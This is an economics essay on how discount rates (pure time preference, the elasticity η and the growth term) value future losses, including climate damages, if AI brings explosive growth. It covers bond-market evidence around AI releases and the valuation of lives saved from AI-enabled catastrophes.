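Dasgupta's main objection to Stern concerned η. Consider an economy in which output is a fixed fraction r of the capital stock, and only saving makes it grow. If people save a fraction s of output, capital and consumption both grow at a rate of s × r. Putting this into the Ramsey rule in place of g gives r = ρ + ηsr, and therefore

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

If capital earns 4 percent, Stern's values imply that people should save 97.5 percent of what they produce. Dasgupta compared this with Britain's savings rate of about 15 percent and called the result patently absurd, because the present generation would have to impoverish itself to benefit much richer descendants. Keeping ρ at 0.1 percent but raising η to 2 lowers the savings rate to 49 percent. An η of 3 lowers it to about 32 percent, and an η of 4 to 24 percent. He concluded that ρ should be close to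 zero and η between 2 and 3, or possibly higher.

Weitzman used the same formula to argue that no one behaves as if Stern's parameters were right. But Nordhaus's parameters don't match actual saving well either. At a 4 percent return, they imply a saving rate of 31 percent, twice the British rate.

The objection depends heavily on the model. The economist Brad DeLong criticised Dasgupta for leaving out technological progress that happens without saving. In the textbook growth model, technology improves by itself, and each extra machine adds less than the one before because the number of workers is limited. The best long-run saving rate in that model can't exceed the share of income that goes to owners of capital, roughly a third, even if ρ is nearly zero and η is 1. Smith's reply to the objection, *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, found that the implied saving rate drops to 26 percent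 with the higher η that Stern later adopted. Dasgupta defended his simple model by arguing that nobody can tell how each parameter affects the results of a large climate model.

AI might make that simple economy more realistic. Extra machines become less useful mainly because there are too few people to work with them. If AI and robots could do all the work, doubling the machines might double output, as Dasgupta assumed. If capital then earned 30 percent a year, Stern's values would imply saving 99.7 percent of output and Nordhaus's 47.5 percent. Replacing Nordhaus's ρ with Stern's would raise the second figure only to 49.8 percent, so almost all of the disagreement would be about η.

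Dasgupta also tests η by comparing a person who lives on $360 a year with one who lives on $36,000. If η is 2, a 1 percent loss to the poor person is as bad as a 50 percent loss to the rich one, and if η is 3, it is as bad as a 93 percent loss. He suspects few people would accept even the 50 percent trade, although he puts limited trust in the test because it leaves out how transfers affect incentives. Fifteen years of 30 percent growth would create a gap of about the same size between present and future consumption. With an η of 2, halving everyone's consumption for a year after such a boom would be about as bad as a 1 percent cut for a year today, even with ρ at zero. Doubts about the trade in Dasgupta's example therefore also apply to using a high η to dismiss losses in a boom.

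Some economists doubted that concern for equality motivated these choices. Thomas Schelling pointed out that rich countries give very little to today's poor, which is hard to reconcile with great moral concern for people harmed by climate change later. Dasgupta replied that rich countries have caused much of the warming, so they are responsible for its victims in a way that they are not for all present poverty. The Ramsey rule does not include this distinction, so a dollar lost in 2046 has the same present value whether the cause was a storm or a company that released an unsafe AI system.

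### Where the gap comes from

In the 2007 figures, the difference in ρ accounts for 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5 percent and Stern's 1.4 percent. The difference in the growth term accounts for the other 2.7. If both men had forecast 2 percent growth, Stern's growth term would have been 2 percent and Nordhaus's 4 percent, so η is responsible for about 2 of the 2.7 points and the growth forecast for the other 0.7. People often remember the dispute as one about ρ, which was accurate in late 2006, when both men used an η of 1, but doesn't fit the 2007 figures.

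If consumption grew by 10 percent a year, Stern's parameters would give a discount rate of 10.1 percent and Nordhaus's would give 21.5 percent. ρ would still account for only 1.4 of the 11.4 points between them. Stern's rate, which critics had attacked as far too low, would be nearly double the rate Nordhaus had proposed in its place. The next table separates the effects of ρ and η by combining each man's ρ with each man's η. It uses the last section's two examples, a $100 loss in 20 years and a permanent 5 percent loss of consumption.

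| ρ and η | $100 loss, 2% growth | $100 loss, 10% growth | Permanent 5% loss, 2% growth | Permanent 5% loss, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1 (Stern) | $66 | $13 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 1.5% and 1 | $50 | $10 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.1% and 2 | $44 | $1.80 | 2.4 years | 0.50 years |
| 1.5% and 2 (Nordhaus) | $33 | $1.36 | 1.4 years | 0.43 years |

Switching from Nordhaus's ρ to Stern's raises the present value of the $100 loss by about a third, however fast the economy grows. At 10 percent growth, that adds about $3 if η is 1 and less than 50 cents if η is 2. At the same growth rate, changing η from 2 to 1 multiplies the present value by more than seven. The choice of ρ therefore matters little when deciding whether a precaution against a fixed money loss in a boom is worth paying for.

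If η is 1 and losses grow with the economy, growth cancels out and only ρ matters. At any growth rate, Stern's ρ makes a permanent 5 percent loss equivalent to losing 50 years of current consumption, 15 times as much as Nordhaus's ρ does. Half of that total comes from losses more than 690 years from now. Nordhaus ridiculed this by imagining a "wrinkle" in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1 percent from 2200 onwards. Stern's method would justify spending more than half of a year's world consumption now to remove it. If η is 2, the far future loses most of its influence, and at 10 percent growth the two values of ρ give nearly the same answer.

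ρ also decides the matter for any harm that is just as bad for rich people as for poor people, because the growth term then doesn't apply. Over 20 years, wellbeing keeps 98 percent of its weight at Stern's ρ and 74 percent at Nordhaus's. Over 100 years the weights are 0.90 and 0.22, so that four or five headaches in 2126 would count about as much as one headache today. An AI boom would leave these weights unchanged. Someone who expects explosive growth and worries mostly about deaths therefore has more at stake in the old argument over ρ than someone who worries about money.

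### Catastrophe and the case for insurance

Weitzman rejected Stern's parameters but thought Stern might still be right, partly because the correct discount rate is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1.4 percent or 6 percent. The present values under the two rates should then be averaged, rather than the rates themselves, which would give 3.7 percent. A dollar in a century is worth about 25 cents today at the low rate and a quarter of a cent at the high one. The average is about 12 cents, which corresponds to a rate of roughly 2 percent. The high rate hardly affects this result because it makes the distant dollar nearly worthless.

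The other reason was the risk of catastrophe. Weitzman suspected that Stern was really worried about a small chance of disastrous warming, and that a very low discount rate was an indirect way of giving that worry some weight. He preferred to address it directly, by estimating the chance of disaster and treating spending on prevention as insurance. In a disaster, consumption falls, so each remaining dollar matters more than a dollar does today. An ordinary growth forecast obscures this because it averages disasters with other outcomes. He also wanted governments to fund early detection, in case waiting for better information was worth more than immediate drastic cuts.

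This is good advice for anyone valuing precautions against AI. Lowering ρ to give a catastrophe more weight would also give more weight to every minor loss in the distant future, and readers couldn't tell that the danger was the reason for the lower ρ. Dasgupta makes the related point that a higher η can justify either more spending on prevention or less. If people in 2046 are certain to be richer, a high η gives their losses less weight. But AI might instead leave them consuming half as much as people do today, in which case an η of 2 makes each dollar they lose count four times as much as a dollar lost now. In an analysis that includes only the boom, a high η will always weaken the case for precaution.

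### What economists and governments did next

Before the Stern Review appeared, Weitzman asked economists for their single best estimate of the discount rate for long-lived environmental projects. Some 2,160 replied, and their answers, published in 2001, averaged about 4 percent. Dasgupta was invited to reply but did not. He explained that a single rate for 300 years or more makes sense only for someone who expects consumption to change at a constant pace throughout.

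*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting and asked about each component of the discount rate separately. The median ρ was 0.5 percent and the most common answer was zero, which suggests that Stern's position had become respectable. The mean was 1.1 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. The median η was 1 and the mean 1.35. The median discount rate was 2 percent and the mean about 2.3 percent, much nearer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's. Putting the mean components into the Ramsey rule gives 3.4 percent, so many respondents must have considered factors the simple rule omits. Respondents thought governments should favour ethical reasoning over market evidence by about 60 to 40.

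The survey is of limited help with explosive growth. The average respondent expected consumption per person to grow by 1.7 percent a year over the long run, and no forecast exceeded 5 percent. The consensus on a discount rate of 2 percent depends largely on the expectation of slow growth. Two experts who agree on that rate, one with an η of 1 and the other with an η of 2, would disagree widely if growth were 10 percent.

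Nordhaus also changed his parameters, mostly η. The 2013 and 2016 versions of DICE kept ρ at 1.5 percent but lowered η from 2 to 1.45. In 2017 Nordhaus put the damage from emissions at $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about $114 per ton of carbon, roughly three times the model's carbon price a decade earlier. Changes to other parts of the model also contributed to the rise. The 2023 version, which Nordhaus wrote with Lint Barrage, lowered η again, to 0.95, and added an explicit premium for risk. Lowering η from 2 to 0.95 reduces the discount rate by about 2 percentage points at 2 percent growth and by 10.5 points at 10 percent growth, far more than anyone in the dispute proposed to reduce it by changing ρ.

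The British Treasury allows for Stern's argument against pure time preference but has not adopted it in its standard discount rate. That rate was still 3.5 percent for the first 30 years when Freeman and Groom reported to the Treasury in June 2026, with lower rates for later years. Growth accounts for 2 points of the 3.5. Another 0.5 is for pure time preference, and 1 is for the risk that some disaster or upheaval will wipe out a project's benefits, which is ten times the risk Stern allowed for. In 2008 the Treasury added guidance for projects that make large and irreversible transfers between generations. Officials can test these projects with pure time preference removed, which lowers the starting rate to 3 percent.

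In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets the discount rates for evaluating regulations in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to use both 3 percent, based on the return on government debt, and 7 percent, based on the return on private capital. The Biden administration replaced these with 2 percent in November 2023. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to reinstate the 2003 version, which brought back both earlier rates. Because these rates come from past market returns, a forecast of an AI boom would not change them. The British Treasury's formula includes a growth forecast, and raising that forecast from 2 to 10 percent would raise the standard rate from 3.5 to 11.5 percent.

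## Which growth rate to use when explosive growth is uncertain

Raising the growth term because of AI requires a growth forecast, and forecasts made in 2026 range from about 2 to 100 percent a year. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect some of the highest in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, thought 30 percent or more was possible within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect the economy to double repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas themselves consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline, which they note would still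 be a huge change.

They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and working back to a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich implies growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich implies 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. The question suits discounting because the discount factor depends on how rich people are when the loss occurs. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, a $100 loss in 15 years is worth $30 today if people are then twice as rich, and less than $3 if they are ten times as rich.

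### Why the forecasts differ

Both camps expect AI to become very capable. Moll and Imas even think a capabilities explosion is already happening. They also accept that a textbook growth model with innocuous-looking numbers can produce explosive growth once machines no longer need people to work with them.

They doubt that all the conditions for explosive growth will hold at once. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy, including research. People would have to keep spending money on whatever AI makes cheap, rather than on personal care, land and other things that still need human labor or scarce materials. Firms would have to invest and find buyers for the extra output, and the economy would have to survive AI-assisted hacking largely intact. Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

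The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a related argument in *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026). He thinks that automating intelligence may well speed up growth, which has stayed near 2 percent in the United States for 150 years, but that "weak links" will slow the acceleration. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

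Suppose a product requires fixed amounts of many tasks. AI makes the tasks that account for half its cost free, and the others stay as expensive as before. The product's cost halves, so the same resources yield twice as much, but no more. Over 15 years, that doubling amounts to the 4.7 percent annual growth in Moll and Imas's example. A tenfold gain requires AI to take over tasks that account for 90 percent of the original cost. Growth can therefore stay modest through years of impressive automation and rise steeply only when few human tasks remain.

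Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of the US economy along these lines. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by then, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner. Much of this disagreement is about timing, which matters a great deal for a loss 20 years away.

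Jones also helped build the model behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026. It has three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. In the "modest" scenario, output is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the "substantial" scenario, it is 8.3 percent higher, and the economy grows at twice its normal rate. In the "extreme" scenario, it is 32.4 percent higher, and yearly growth reaches 15 percent. Some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while more than one thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

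Even the extreme scenario has a limited effect on the present value of losses before 2030. If consumption rises in line with output, a $100 loss in 2030 is worth about $56 today in the extreme scenario and $85 if growth stays at 2 percent. For people who live on their wages, the loss is still worth roughly $85 on average in the extreme scenario, because total labour income is about the same as it would be without AI.

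All these forecasts are for output, but the Ramsey rule uses consumption growth. Output and consumption growth can diverge in an investment boom. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that capital spending by five large technology firms equalled 0.6 percent of US output in 2022 and will reach 2.4 percent in 2026. Output that goes into data centres cannot be consumed, so consumption may lag behind output early in a boom and catch up later.

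### Averaging discount factors instead of growth rates

Putting the average of the growth forecasts into the Ramsey rule is a questionable way to handle uncertainty between them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that consumption will grow by 30 percent a year for the next 20 years, and a 90 percent chance that it will grow by 2 percent. Average growth is then 4.8 percent, and the rule gives a discount rate of 8.2 percent. At that rate, a $100 loss that is certain to occur in 20 years would be valued at $19 today.

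That is less than half the right answer. The loss is worth $45 today if growth is slow and 1 cent if there is a boom. Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives $40. In terms of discount factors,

0.9 × e^(−0.04 × 20) + 0.1 × e^(−0.46 × 20) = 0.404

which corresponds to a discount rate of 4.5 percent. A 10 percent chance that the loss will hardly matter can't take away more than 10 percent of its value. Averaging the growth rates takes away more than half, because it treats a small chance of enormous wealth as if it made people moderately richer for certain.

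The table shows how far apart the two methods are when a boom is more likely.

| Chance of 30% growth (otherwise 2%) | Average growth | $100 loss in 20 years, using average growth | $100 loss in 20 years, averaging discount factors | Correct discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | $45 | $45 | 4.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | $19 | $40 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 16% | 67 cents | $22 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 27.2% | 2 cents | $4.50 | 15.5% |

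Someone who is 90 percent sure of a boom should still pay up to $4.50 today to prevent the loss. The effect is similar but smaller for losses that grow with the economy. At a 10 percent chance of a boom, a permanent 5 percent loss of consumption is worth 2.3 years of today's consumption, while using the average growth rate would give 1.5 years.

This is the reasoning behind Weitzman's advice to average present values when the discount rate is uncertain. Averaging also makes the combined discount rate lower for more distant losses, because the boom case adds almost nothing to their average present value. With a 10 percent chance of a boom, the rate is 7.5 percent for a loss one year away, 5 percent at ten years and 4.1 percent at a hundred.

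Gollier later pointed out that averaging future values instead of present ones seems to give the opposite result. If $1 earns 4 percent a year in the slow case and 46 percent in the boom, after 20 years it will have grown to $2.23 or to about $9,900. The expected value is about $990, so 10 cents invested today would on average cover the $100 loss. But a dollar in the boom does only about one eight-thousandth as much good as a dollar today. After allowing for that and for pure time preference, both the $9,900 and the $2.23 are worth exactly $1 today, so investing the dollar does no more good than spending it now. Averaging the discount factors already makes this allowance, because each factor includes the marginal utility of the people who will bear the loss.

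For a loss that is certain, the average present value depends more on whether AI doubles ordinary growth than on how fast growth would be in a boom. The $100 loss is worth 91 cents at 15 percent growth and 1 cent at 30 percent. If a boom has a 10 percent chance, changing its growth rate from 30 percent to 15 therefore raises the average by 9 cents. Changing growth in the other 90 percent of cases from 2 percent to 4.5, the middle of Moll and Imas's baseline, lowers the average from $40 to $19.

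### The precautionary term

Textbooks often allow for uncertain growth by adding a term to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²V

Here g is average growth and V is the variance of growth. The last part is the precautionary term. Marginal utility rises more when consumption falls by a given percentage than it drops when consumption rises by the same percentage. Uncertainty about growth therefore makes an extra future dollar more valuable on average, so people save more as a precaution.

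The term is tiny for ordinary ups and downs in growth. If growth typically varies by 2 percentage points from year to year, and one year's growth doesn't help predict the next year's, the term lowers the discount rate by less than 0.05 points. Uncertainty about the long-run growth rate has a bigger effect, because if that rate is lower than expected, consumption falls further below its expected path every year. V in the formula must then be multiplied by the number of years. If the long-run rate might easily be 2 points higher or lower than expected, the term lowers a 20-year discount rate by 0.9 points.

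The formula for the precautionary term gives the wrong answer when an AI boom is possible. In the example with a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, growth has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 8.4 points. The precautionary term would lower the 20-year discount rate by almost 16 points, from 8.2 percent to about −8 percent, but the correct reduction is 3.7 points. The formula assumes that growth follows a bell curve, which would imply a 28 percent chance that consumption shrinks for 20 years, although the example contains no such possibility. When an analyst is uncertain between a few very different scenarios, it is safer to average their discount factors directly.

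In Wachter and Wachter's model of the AI transition, uncertainty greatly reduces how much expected growth raises the interest rate on safe loans. They estimate that long-run growth would have to average about 7 percent a year to justify what technology firms are investing, but much of that average comes from productivity booms that may never arrive. With η at 1, 5 extra points of certain growth would raise the safe rate by 5 points. In their model it rises by only about half a point. They set risk aversion at 3, separately from people's willingness to shift spending over time, so the cases without further booms strongly affect the result.

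### Which AI losses would come with a boom

The calculations so far assume that the $100 loss will happen however fast the economy grows, but many AI harms are more likely in one growth scenario than in another. The loss has a present value of a tenth of a cent if it happens only in a boom that has a 10 percent chance, and $40 if it happens only when growth is slow. The next table adds a 1 percent chance that consumption in 20 years will be half what it is today.

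| Scenario | Probability | Consumption in 20 years, relative to today | Value today of $100 lost in that scenario | Value after allowing for its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 10% | 403 times | 1 cent | 0.1 cents |
| Slow growth | 89% | 1.5 times | $45 | $40 |
| Collapse | 1% | 0.5 times | $232 | $2.32 |

The collapse is a tenth as likely as the boom, but preventing a $100 loss in the collapse is worth more than 2,000 times as much as preventing one in the boom. An analyst valuing a precaution therefore needs to know in which scenario it would prevent losses.

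Some losses can occur only if AI transforms the economy. For example, if robots ran most factories, a faulty update might stop production everywhere for a day, but by then robots would already have made people very rich. The argument for ignoring a fixed money loss is strongest for such losses, although a halt to all production would probably cost more in a larger economy.

Other losses depend on AI failing to deliver a boom. Wachter and Wachter note that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. If AI disappoints, the firms' lenders and shareholders will lose money at a time when nobody has grown much richer. A regulator who limited banks' lending to data centres would protect people in this slow-growth case. A discount rate of 4 percent would therefore suit the benefits of the limit better than a rate of 46 percent.

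Cyberattacks are harder to assign to a growth case, because AI could make them possible before it causes a boom. Jones argues that weak links delay the gains from AI, since the economy needs nearly all of them to improve, but may bring the dangers forward, since an attacker needs to damage only one. An AI that is superhuman at writing software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory while growth was still close to 2 percent. Most of the damage from such attacks would then belong in the slow case, or in the collapse case if the attacks were bad enough.

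Forecasts of fast growth can also depend on assumptions about safety. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world of autonomous AI agents with one in which AI remains a tool, and finds that the agents add 3.8 percentage points a year to growth between 2025 and 2045. The simulation assumes that developers solve the safety problems. Anthropic leaves catastrophic risks out of its scenarios, and Moll and Imas treat the absence of ruinous cyberattacks as a condition for explosive growth. It would be a mistake to use growth rates from such forecasts to discount the damage from unsafe AI, because growth will probably be lower than forecast if that damage occurs.

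### What interest rates can reveal about expected growth

The 10 percent chance of a boom used so far is arbitrary. We might find a better figure by using the Ramsey rule in reverse, to infer the growth investors expect from interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save and would like to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, growth of 1 percent a year implies a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent.

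People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In the formula, a yearly risk of extinction acts like extra pure time preference, so a risk of 1 percent a year adds about 1 percentage point to the interest rate. The prospect of either utopia or extinction therefore raises interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction risk lowers them, while faster growth could raise them through higher profits or lower them through higher interest rates.

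Chow and his co-authors tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds, whose yields measure real rates fairly directly. Their data start in 1985 for Britain and 1999 for the United States. To cover more countries, they also estimated real rates by taking the rates on ordinary bonds, subtracting professional ten-year inflation forecasts, which were available for 89 countries, and adjusting for the risk of government default. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and economies grew faster in the years after real rates were high. To check that growth expectations were the cause, they looked at bursts of valuable new patents, which should change expected growth for reasons unrelated to interest rates, and found the same link.

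*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) reports that the June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and his co-authors still finds that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier researchers had mostly found a weak or even negative relationship, but they used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation. The evidence still comes from ordinary growth. Chow and his co-authors' main regressions exclude cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so applying the relationship to 30 percent growth goes far beyond the data.

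When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in early 2023, the real rate on ten-year US bonds was 1.6 percent. They concluded that investors did not think either explosive growth or extinction was very likely in the next 30 to 50 years. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded at the end of March, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 or 25 years but well within the historical range. He still took it as evidence against 30 percent growth in the next decade, and perhaps the next two, but said that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

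A long-term rate is much less sensitive to an unlikely boom than the benchmark of 31 percent suggests, for the same reason that averaging growth rates gives the wrong answer. If there is a 10 percent chance that a bond's payment will be worthless to its owner, because everyone is either extremely rich or dead, the bond loses at most 10 percent of its price. For a 30-year bond, that adds at most 0.35 percentage points to the yearly rate, while a 25 percent chance adds at most about 1 point and a 50 percent chance at most 2.3 points. A real rate of 2.75 percent is therefore quite compatible with investors seeing a 10 percent chance of a boom or extinction within 30 years, but it is hard to reconcile with them thinking one is more likely than not, since that belief alone would account for most of the rate.

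We can't infer much more from the level of the rate. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, the Ramsey rule implies a rate of 4 percent at ordinary growth, which is higher than the 2.75 percent that investors could get in March 2026. Something else, such as precaution or a large supply of savings, must be holding rates down, and it could also be hiding part of AI's effect on them. Changes in rates when news about AI arrives might be more informative.

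### Bond yields around AI releases

Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took the possibility of explosive growth seriously, impressive releases should have raised bond yields, the returns investors get by buying bonds at current prices. Instead, yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks later.

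Thirty releases in a busy period for financial markets could easily show a pattern by chance, so they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Yields rarely fell as much in the three weeks either side of the random dates as they had around the real releases. Over six weeks either side, the evidence was weaker and was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of bonds tested. They also divided the releases by whether the typical forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved closer or further away. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where it moved closer and barely changed around the other 13.

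Under the standard theory, these results are very odd. They imply that an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over all 30 releases, the fall in that chance adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.9 percent. That alone should have pushed the real rate well above the 1.6 percent of early 2023. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

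One possible explanation for low interest rates is that the people who set the price of safe bonds don't expect to share in the boom. In a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to earn less from work and wants safe savings. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes the result: growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. These savers resemble the clerk in the earlier example, whose income barely grows while the average soars. If the model is right, a low interest rate is partly a sign that many people expect to be left behind, and money losses that fall on them should be discounted at a low rate too.

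Another possibility is that the winners save most of their gains, which increases the supply of savings and lowers rates. Growth might also make government debt safer by raising tax revenue. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the underlying value of US government debt. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default around the releases, and that price should have fallen if safer debt were the main reason. Trammell's point about new products is another possible explanation. If AI keeps inventing things worth buying, money stays useful to rich people, so they have more reason to save for the boom.

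Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise real rates because firms will borrow to invest and households will save less. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, believes AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, examined the underlying real rate, meaning the short-term rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Most estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. But its changes over the three-day periods around AI releases, when investors learned most about new models, add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

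Forecasters in the second half of 2026 also did not seem to expect explosive growth. In August, Klein argued in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) that real rates were lower than they should be if AI brought a lasting productivity boom like that of the late 1990s, when output per hour grew by 3.6 percent a year instead of 1.7 percent. The professional forecasts that Haver Analytics tracks put US policy rates at about 3.25 percent in the long run, or about 1.25 percent in real terms if inflation is at the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target.

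### Using a market rate to value AI losses

These low rates are moderately strong evidence that investors do not think a widely shared boom with 30 percent growth is the most likely future. They are weak evidence against a one-in-ten chance of such a boom, or against a boom that enriches only a few people, and almost no evidence about whether growth will be 2 or 5 percent. Investors can also be wrong. Chow and his co-authors point out that interest rates would not move at all if nobody in the market foresaw the boom or the catastrophe.

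Even if investors' forecasts were perfect, the rate on a safe bond would suit only a loss that is equally likely in a boom, a slump or an ordinary year. In the table with three scenarios, the combined rate for such a loss is 4.3 percent over 20 years. Suppose an analyst uses that rate for an attack that could cost $100 only in the boom. The expected loss is $10, and its present value comes out at $4.23, more than 4,000 times the correct value. For an attack that could cost $100 only in the collapse, the expected loss is $1 and the same method gives 42 cents, but the correct value is $2.32.

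## Why avoided deaths are not discounted like money

The losses in the calculations so far were sums of money or shares of consumption. Many people who want a pause are more worried that AI will kill people. An extra year of life does at least as much good for a rich person as for a poor one, unlike an extra dollar.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in an appendix on discounting in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival. Ord accepts the growth term for money and for the things money easily buys, but not for a catastrophe that kills people, because richer people would if anything lose more by dying. For such a catastrophe Ord sets ηg to zero, which leaves only the discount on wellbeing itself. *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change* similarly argues that the growth rationale does not fit the most important long-term harms of a warmer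 climate.

Governments already put a money value on preventing deaths, and they should discount this money like any other. But the money value of a life rises as people get richer, so this approach still leads to Ord's conclusion.

### How the growth term cancels

Suppose a precaution gives someone one extra year of life at date t. If we count being dead as zero, the year adds wellbeing of U(c_t). Dividing by marginal utility at that date, U′(c_t), converts this wellbeing into consumption. The result, U(c_t)/U′(c_t), is the value of a life-year. To express it in today's consumption, we multiply by the discount factor behind the Ramsey rule, which is e^(−ρt) × U′(c_t)/U′(c_0):

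U(c_t)/U′(c_t) × e^(−ρt) × U′(c_t)/U′(c_0) = e^(−ρt) × U(c_t)/U′(c_0)

Growth makes each future dollar matter less, but it raises the number of dollars that a life-year is worth in the same proportion. Future marginal utility, U′(c_t), therefore cancels, which removes the growth term from the discount rate and leaves only pure time preference, ρ. Growth still increases U(c_t), the wellbeing in the extra year.

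Evaluating this formula requires the level of wellbeing as well as marginal utility. With η at 2, the isoelastic function is −1/c, which is always negative and would make every life worse than death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, solves this by adding a constant, ū, so that U(c) = ū − 1/c. The constant doesn't change marginal utility, so it isn't needed to discount money. Wellbeing in a year can't exceed ū, however much people consume.

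Jones works out the constant ū from what Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying. A typical value of a statistical life is about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 more years to live, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a life-year is worth roughly six years of consumption. A life-year can be worth more than the person consumes in that year because the last dollar someone spends buys much less wellbeing than the first. If we count today's consumption as 1, then ū − 1 equals 6, so ū is 7.

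The table uses this calibration, with ρ at 1 percent, for a life-year saved 20 years from now. The last column shows the result if an analyst keeps the life-year's value at six years of today's consumption but still discounts it at the full Ramsey rate.

| Yearly growth | Value of the life-year when saved, at today's prices | Present value, in years of today's consumption | Present value if the life-year's value never rises |
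|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $560,000 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 10% | $15 million | 5.6 | 0.09 |
| 30% | $46 billion | 5.7 | 0.00003 |

At 10 percent growth the Ramsey rate is 21 percent, and discounting a fixed value at that rate gives a result about 62 times too low. At 30 percent growth the result is about 190,000 times too low. At 2 percent growth the same mistake cuts the value by only a little more than half, so it could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary appraisal.

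The value of $46 billion for one year of life describes how people would trade money against very small risks. The average person in that economy consumes $16 million a year. To avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing a year of life, they would pay about $46,000, or 0.3 percent of their yearly consumption, because little else they could buy with it would improve their life more. Jones cites his earlier work, which found that as a society gets richer, it may do best to slow its growth or direct more of its research towards saving lives.

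The figure of six years of consumption is rough, but halving it to three would roughly halve the value of a life-year both now and in 2046. The choice of η matters more. If η is 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, and the present value of the life-year unexpectedly rises with growth, from 5.2 years of consumption at 2 percent growth to 9.8 at 30 percent. Nobody knows the marginal utility of people hundreds of times richer than today, but it cancels out of the calculation whatever η is.

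### An attack that costs both money and lives

Suppose a cyberattack in 20 years would cause $100 million of damage at today's prices and kill ten people, each with 40 years left to live. If it happened today, the deaths would be as bad as the damage, assuming a value of $10 million per statistical life. The next table values each lost year of life at the time it would have been lived, again with ρ at 1 percent and η at 2.

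| Yearly growth | Present value of the $100 million of damage | Present value of the ten deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $37 million | $70 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $75 million |
| 30% | $500 | $76 million |

If an AI boom is coming, almost all the benefit of preventing the attack therefore comes from the lives saved. Counting only the economic damage avoided would put the benefit close to zero.

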